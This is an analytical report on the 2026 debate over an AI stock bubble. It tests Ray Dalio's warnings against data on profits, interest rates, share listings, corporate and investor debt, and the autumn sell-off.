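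The best of the newer studies is *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues. They surveyed almost 6,000 executives at companies chosen to represent the economies of the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, instead of relying on volunteers at conferences. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

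A gain of 1.4% across the US economy would be worth more than $400 billion a year, which is of the same order as the $277 billion in the example above, and the largest AI companies also sell worldwide. But customers will keep some of the gain for themselves, so it could justify perhaps a year of spending at the 2026 rate but not several. Investors who think today's prices are fair must expect AI to do considerably more than these executives expected. The investors may well be right, since the executives answered before most of the progress of 2026, and Anthropic's sales suggest that many customers have since found uses worth paying for.

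### What would settle the dispute

Profits in 2027 will be the most direct test of whether AI stock prices had run ahead of profits, especially if the four large buyers stop increasing their spending. Profits would then hold up only if companies were earning enough from AI to replace the boost from growing chip sales.

| What to watch | Would support Dalio | Would support his critics |
|---|---|---|
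| S&P 500 profit per share in 2027 | Below the $367 of 2026 | Close to the forecast of $428 |
| Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta | Recovers only when they cut spending | Recovers because revenue catches up |
| Chips bought in 2023 and 2024 | Large write-offs or shorter schedules | Still earning good rents in 2029 |
| AI revenue from outside customers | Levels off well below $277 billion a year | Passes that level and keeps growing with spending |
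| Company surveys | Most firms still report no effect on productivity | Measured gains well above 1.4% |

The revenue test should soon become easier to apply. Until it listed in November 2026, Anthropic could choose which sales figures to publish and when. As a public company, it has to report revenue, costs and losses every quarter, so investors will be able to see how much of its revenue is left after computing costs.

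## Whether rising rates, share sales and debt would force investors to sell

Dalio expects a bubble to burst when investors need cash. Three of the four triggers he has named grew stronger in 2026: bond yields rose, SpaceX went public in the largest listing ever, and technology companies borrowed heavily to build data centres. AI stocks then fell sharply between early October and late November. Most of the evidence suggests that investors sold because they had become less hopeful about AI companies' future earnings, though some probably sold because they needed cash.

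### Interest rates did not fall

In January, Dalio expected the Federal Reserve to lean towards lower rates under its next chair, which he thought would inflate bubbles. Kevin Warsh had taken over as chair by June, and President Trump was still calling for lower rates in October. But the Federal Reserve (2026) held its rate at 3.5% to 3.75% from January through July. Its committee voted 12 to 0 for this in June and 9 to 3 in July, when it noted that business investment was strong and inflation was still above its 2% target.

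By the autumn, traders were betting on higher rates. On 7 October, users of the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a rise during 2026 at 80%, according to a post collected alongside 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio warns the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026). On 1 December, futures prices implied a nearly 90% chance that the Fed would raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point at its 8–9 December meeting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

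A weak jobs report on 4 December changed traders' expectations of interest rates in 2027 more than their expectations for that month. Employers had cut 6,000 more jobs in November than they added, whereas economists had expected a gain of about 85,000. Traders still put the chance of a December rate rise at about 95%, but they now expected two more quarter-point rises in 2027 instead of three, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). They also saw less chance of an unusually large rise in December, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

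Higher inflation makes Dalio's theory more worrying, because he thinks only a central bank can relieve a general shortage of money. The Fed cut rates quickly when the dotcom bubble burst, but it would find this harder while consumers expect prices to rise 3.5% over the next year, as they did in a University of Michigan survey in early December. In June, Lichtenberg reported, Dalio said that slow growth combined with high inflation would put the Fed in an almost impossible position.

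The yield on the ten-year US government bond rose from a little over 4% in January to 5.08% on 3 December, then slipped to 5.02% after the jobs report. A rise in interest rates from 4.2% to 5% lowers the present value of a profit due in twenty years by about 14%. US stocks still rose over the same period because analysts raised their profit forecasts by much more than that.

Dalio's other forecast about interest rates was less accurate. In June he saw early signs of a government debt crisis because long-term rates were rising relative to short-term ones, the dollar was weakening and investors were moving into gold. By December, all three trends had reversed. That is evidence against an imminent crisis in US government debt, but not against his theory that rising short-term rates typically burst bubbles.

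### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

SpaceX's shares were trading below their listing price by early August, according to Lichtenberg. The rating agency S&P expected the company to spend more cash than it brought in until 2029, so it may have to borrow or sell more shares. Anthropic, which had been aiming for a value close to $1 trillion, listed on 19 November. OpenAI had also filed for a listing, and some analysts expected it to be worth more than $1 trillion. By August, its planned date had slipped from late 2026 towards 2027, and on 4 December a 2027 listing was still only a possibility, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

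Lamont's estimate that companies had become net sellers of stock includes SpaceX at its full market value. This greatly overstates how much cash the listing required, because existing owners keep most of the shares when a company goes public. If a company worth $1 trillion sells 5% of its shares, buyers need $50 billion, or about 0.07% of the roughly $70 trillion value of all US shares.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that the stock market loses about $5 of value for each dollar investors take out. If the buyers in the example raise their $50 billion by selling other shares, those shares would lose about $250 billion, or 0.4% of the market's value. It would take many listings of that size to cause a crash on their own.

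More shares can reach the market later, because founders, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing. If the owners of another 20% of the $1 trillion company then want cash, new buyers have to put up $200 billion, four times as much as at the listing. Dalio's point about issuance is more convincing here, because a listing lets people who are wealthy on paper start selling their shares.

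Selling shares can also protect a company from a squeeze. Dalio said on the August podcast that a friend who ran an AI company was raising hundreds of millions of dollars because he expected a downturn and wanted to buy struggling competitors. A company with that much cash would be a buyer in a bust, when buyers are scarce according to Dalio's theory. But the money comes from investors, who then have less to spend on other shares.

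### Companies and investors in debt

The largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in November in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In its Financial Stability Report that month, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made trouble in one place more likely to spread. The financing is circular because suppliers often invest in the AI companies that buy from them, so the same bad news can hurt a lender, its borrower and the borrower's customers. The Bank also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls.

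The richest companies can easily afford this debt. An extra percentage point of interest on all $300 billion would cost the whole group $3 billion a year, while Alphabet alone made a profit of $132 billion in 2025. Bondholders also can't demand early repayment just because a company's share price has fallen. Alphabet and Microsoft are therefore unlikely to be forced to sell, even with yields well above 5%.

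Companies with less profit are much less able to absorb higher interest rates. For example, a data centre company that owes $30 billion and earns $3 billion a year before interest would have $600 million left after paying interest at 8%, but nothing left at 10%. Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave have both borrowed to build data centres for customers that include OpenAI. On 4 December, when investors learned that OpenAI's revenue had fallen short of its target, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Oracle's reached their lowest level in more than three years.

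AI companies also compete for lenders with the US government. Morgan Stanley expected AI-related borrowing worldwide to exceed $500 billion in 2026, according to a forecast linked in Tan (2026), *AI bubble may burst soon amid financing concentration, rising rates*. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year and collects about $5 trillion, so it borrows around $2 trillion, about four times the AI figure. Dalio told a conference in Singapore in October that this supply of debt was pushing interest rates up. The pressure on AI companies could therefore come largely from government borrowing.

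Investors' own borrowing can force sales more directly. In autumn 2025, they owed a record $1.2 trillion on loans against their shares. On the August podcast, Dalio gave the example of someone who borrows against $100 of shares in an AI company and still owes the whole loan after the shares fall to $25.

Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which Dalio criticised on the same podcast, have to sell whenever prices fall. A fund that promises twice the market's daily return might hold $200 of shares for every $100 of investors' money. When the Nasdaq composite fell 2.37% on 4 December, a fund that followed it would have lost $4.74, leaving $195.26 of shares and $95.26 of investors' money. To get back to twice its investors' money, it would have had to sell $4.74 of shares. A fund that promises three times the daily return would have had to sell $14.22. These funds also buy when prices rise, so they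 make both rises and falls larger.

### Why a wealth tax had not forced anyone to sell

California's proposed tax on billionaires could not have caused the selling in autumn 2026. The one-time 5% tax would fall due in 2027, and people could spread payments over five years. Its sponsors expected it to raise about $100 billion. Even if billionaires sold US shares to pay all of it in five equal payments, they would sell $20 billion a year, or about 0.03% of the market's value.

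Some owners might sell early to have the cash ready, or leave the state. But the tax Dalio warned about in November 2025 was national and would require $1 trillion to $2 trillion every year, at least 50 times as much. Wealth taxes remain the least tested part of his argument, though IANS reported that he was still naming them as a possible trigger in October 2026.

### The fall in AI stocks

The S&P 500 gained 13% from the day of Dalio's January post to its record on 6 October. It lost nearly all of that gain in the next six and a half weeks, then recovered a little under half the loss. The table shows closing levels.

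| Date in 2026 | S&P 500 | Change since 5 January | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 6,902 | – | Dalio posts his warning |
| 6 October | 7,818 | +13.3% | Record high |
| 20 November | 6,910 | +0.1% | Low point of the sell-off |
| 27 November | 7,298 | +5.7% | End of a strong week for AI stocks |
| 3 December | 7,406 | +7.3% | AI stocks continue to recover |
| 4 December | 7,297 | +5.7% | AI stocks fall again |

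The fall from the record to the low was 11.6%, which is a correction by the usual definition but far smaller than the losses of 1929 or 2000. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07 on 4 December. The figure of 7,301.65 in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026) is a reading from just before the close. The Nasdaq composite closed at 24,186.78 that day, about 3% above its level on 5 January.

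Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that both indexes were on track for their worst November since 2008. The decline was less severe than that comparison suggests, because November is usually a good month for shares. The S&P 500 did not lose as much as 1% in any November from 2009 to 2025.

Investors who sold said they were worried about the cost of AI, the borrowing that paid for it and the returns it would bring, according to Reuters. They also cited Alphabet's search business, which had grown more slowly than analysts expected. The S&P 500 then gained 5.6% in the week to 27 November, its best week in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026).

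On 4 December the index fell 1.5%, erasing that week's gain. According to reports that day, OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, which must have been about $62 billion. Revenue had more than doubled since March but had barely grown in the past two months, and the company's latest model, GPT-6.2, had received a muted response. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day.

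Nvidia fell 7.8% that day, only partly because of fears about AI demand. The news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report, and a day earlier senators had questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. But the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom fell by about as much.

### Forced selling or a change of opinion?

Investors who need cash tend to sell whatever they can, but the autumn's losses mostly fit a pattern of investors selling particular shares they had lost confidence in. The table compares 24/7 Wall St.'s readings for 7 October and 4 December, which can differ from official closes by a few tenths of a percent.

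| Index | What it covers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | Large companies, mostly technology | −14% |
| S&P 500 | About 500 large companies | −7% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large companies | −1% |
| Russell 2000 | Smaller companies | −1% |

The result for smaller companies is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that rising interest rates caused the fall. Smaller companies tend to have more debt relative to their profits than the technology giants, and more of it at rates that change with the market. If higher borrowing costs had been the main cause, the Russell 2000 should have fallen more than the Nasdaq 100.

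Interest rates moved in AI stocks' favour on 4 December. The ten-year yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, which raised the present value of a profit due in twenty years by about 1%. Technology shares in the S&P 500 still lost more than 3.8%, although more shares in the index rose than fell. Investors were also buying government bonds for safety, whereas in a severe cash shortage they may have to sell even those.

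The recovery also suggests that investors were not being forced to sell. AMD's shares rose 8.4% on 1 December, when the driverless car company Waymo chose its processors, and fell 8% three days later. Investors appear to have revised their view of each company as news arrived. Reuters described some of the buyers in late November as bargain hunters, so at least some investors had cash and were willing to buy.

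There are also signs of forced selling, such as November's fall in gold, which one analyst linked to investors covering their stock losses. The quick rebound after 20 November is also consistent with forced selling, because prices often recover once the sellers have raised the cash they need. Forced selling could even cause a fall confined to AI stocks, since people who borrow to invest may own more of those stocks than other investors.

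However, such sales were probably too small to explain most of the fall. If lenders had demanded repayment of a tenth of the $1.2 trillion that investors owed, investors would have had to sell $120 billion of shares. By Gabaix and Koijen's estimate, this would have lowered the market's value by about $600 billion, or less than 1%. Anthropic's listing came one day before the low, but a single sale of new shares would also have had a small effect.

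The 11.6% fall shows that AI stocks can lose a good deal of value without a general shortage of cash. It doesn't refute Dalio's account of how bubbles burst, because a fall followed by a partial recovery may not be a burst. A change of opinion can also lead to a shortage later. If investors doubt OpenAI's growth, OpenAI will find it harder to raise money, and the companies that borrowed to build data centres for it may then have trouble repaying their lenders.

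### How Dalio's warnings changed

Dalio's warnings became more urgent during 2026, and he put more weight on debt and interest rates.

| When | Where | His view of the bubble | What he thought could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Post on X | In its "early stages" | Named no trigger and expected lower rates to inflate bubbles |
| 3 June | Bloomberg Television | "Close to—not at" the levels of 1929 and 2000 | Owners selling to pay debts or taxes |
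| August | *The Diary of a CEO* podcast | "Classic signs" of a bubble | Rising rates and share sales |
| September | World Economic Forum video | A bubble with "devastating effects on many people" | Too much investment and debt |
| 7 October | Conference in Singapore | Close to the point where it begins to burst | Rising debt and interest rates |

Some of these statements are about the effects of a bust rather than its timing. In the September video, which Pringle (2026) covered in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, Dalio described the damage a bust would do and also called AI one of the biggest productivity-enhancing forces. On the August podcast, he said he worried more about the political conflict that might follow.

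Dalio was most specific in October, when he said that the supply of debt was putting pressure on interest rates and that the bubble would begin to burst when higher rates took effect. Tan reported that he placed markets just before that point, saying, "I think we're close to that." He did not give a date or say how high rates would have to go.

Dalio's view changed a lot in nine months, from "early stages" to nearly bursting, but his theory can explain the change. It holds that investors' need for cash matters more than high prices. In January he expected the Fed to make borrowing cheaper, which would have prolonged the bubble. By October, traders expected the Fed to raise rates instead, which under his theory is a good reason to expect an earlier end.

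His October warning was well timed. He gave it the day after the S&P 500 set a record, and by 4 December the index had lost almost 7%. But the sell-off is weak evidence for the cause he named, because it hit AI companies much harder than indebted smaller ones and the news behind it was largely about revenue. His earlier warnings were less well timed, since shares kept rising after them.

His November advice to plan for a 50% loss was about how much risk savers should take, not a forecast that shares would fall by half.

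### Cash-rich companies and patient owners

Conrad DeQuadros, head of economics at Citi Wealth, argued in August that US companies were in a stronger position than in past investment bubbles. Pringle quotes him as saying that profit margins came under pressure in those bubbles but were now close to record highs. A company with high profits and little debt can get through a bad year without selling anything.

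Most shares also belong to people with enough money to wait rather than sell. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 0.1% of American households owned $16.15 trillion of shares and stock funds, while the poorest half owned $0.37 trillion, according to Federal Reserve data cited by Pringle. But even wealthy investors may have to sell if they have borrowed against their shares and the price falls far enough.

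This is a good answer to the claim that investors in general would have to sell, but a weaker one to the claim that prices would fall, because owners who never trade do not set the price. Patient owners can avoid selling at a low price, but they may have to wait many years for a better one.

The profits that make companies look safe may also be temporary. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs wrote in August that technology did not appear to have a valuation bubble but might have an "earnings bubble", in which prices look reasonable only because profits are unusually high. Peter Berezin of the research firm BCA made the same argument and compared the AI companies with banks before 2008, according to Lichtenberg. If they are right, some of the cash meant to protect companies in a bust comes from the boom.

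The largest buyers of AI chips could protect their cash by building less. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta cut their planned spending of $725 billion by a fifth, they would save $145 billion a year without selling any shares. But their suppliers would lose that much in annual sales, which is more than Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia's shares could then fall a long way even if none of its shareholders needed money.

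OpenAI has fewer choices because it depends on investors to pay for its losses. If it sold new shares at a valuation of $750 billion to cover the $35 billion loss it has forecast for 2027, the buyers would own about 4.5% of the company. At half that valuation, they would own about 8.5%, and existing investors' shares would be valued at the lower price too.
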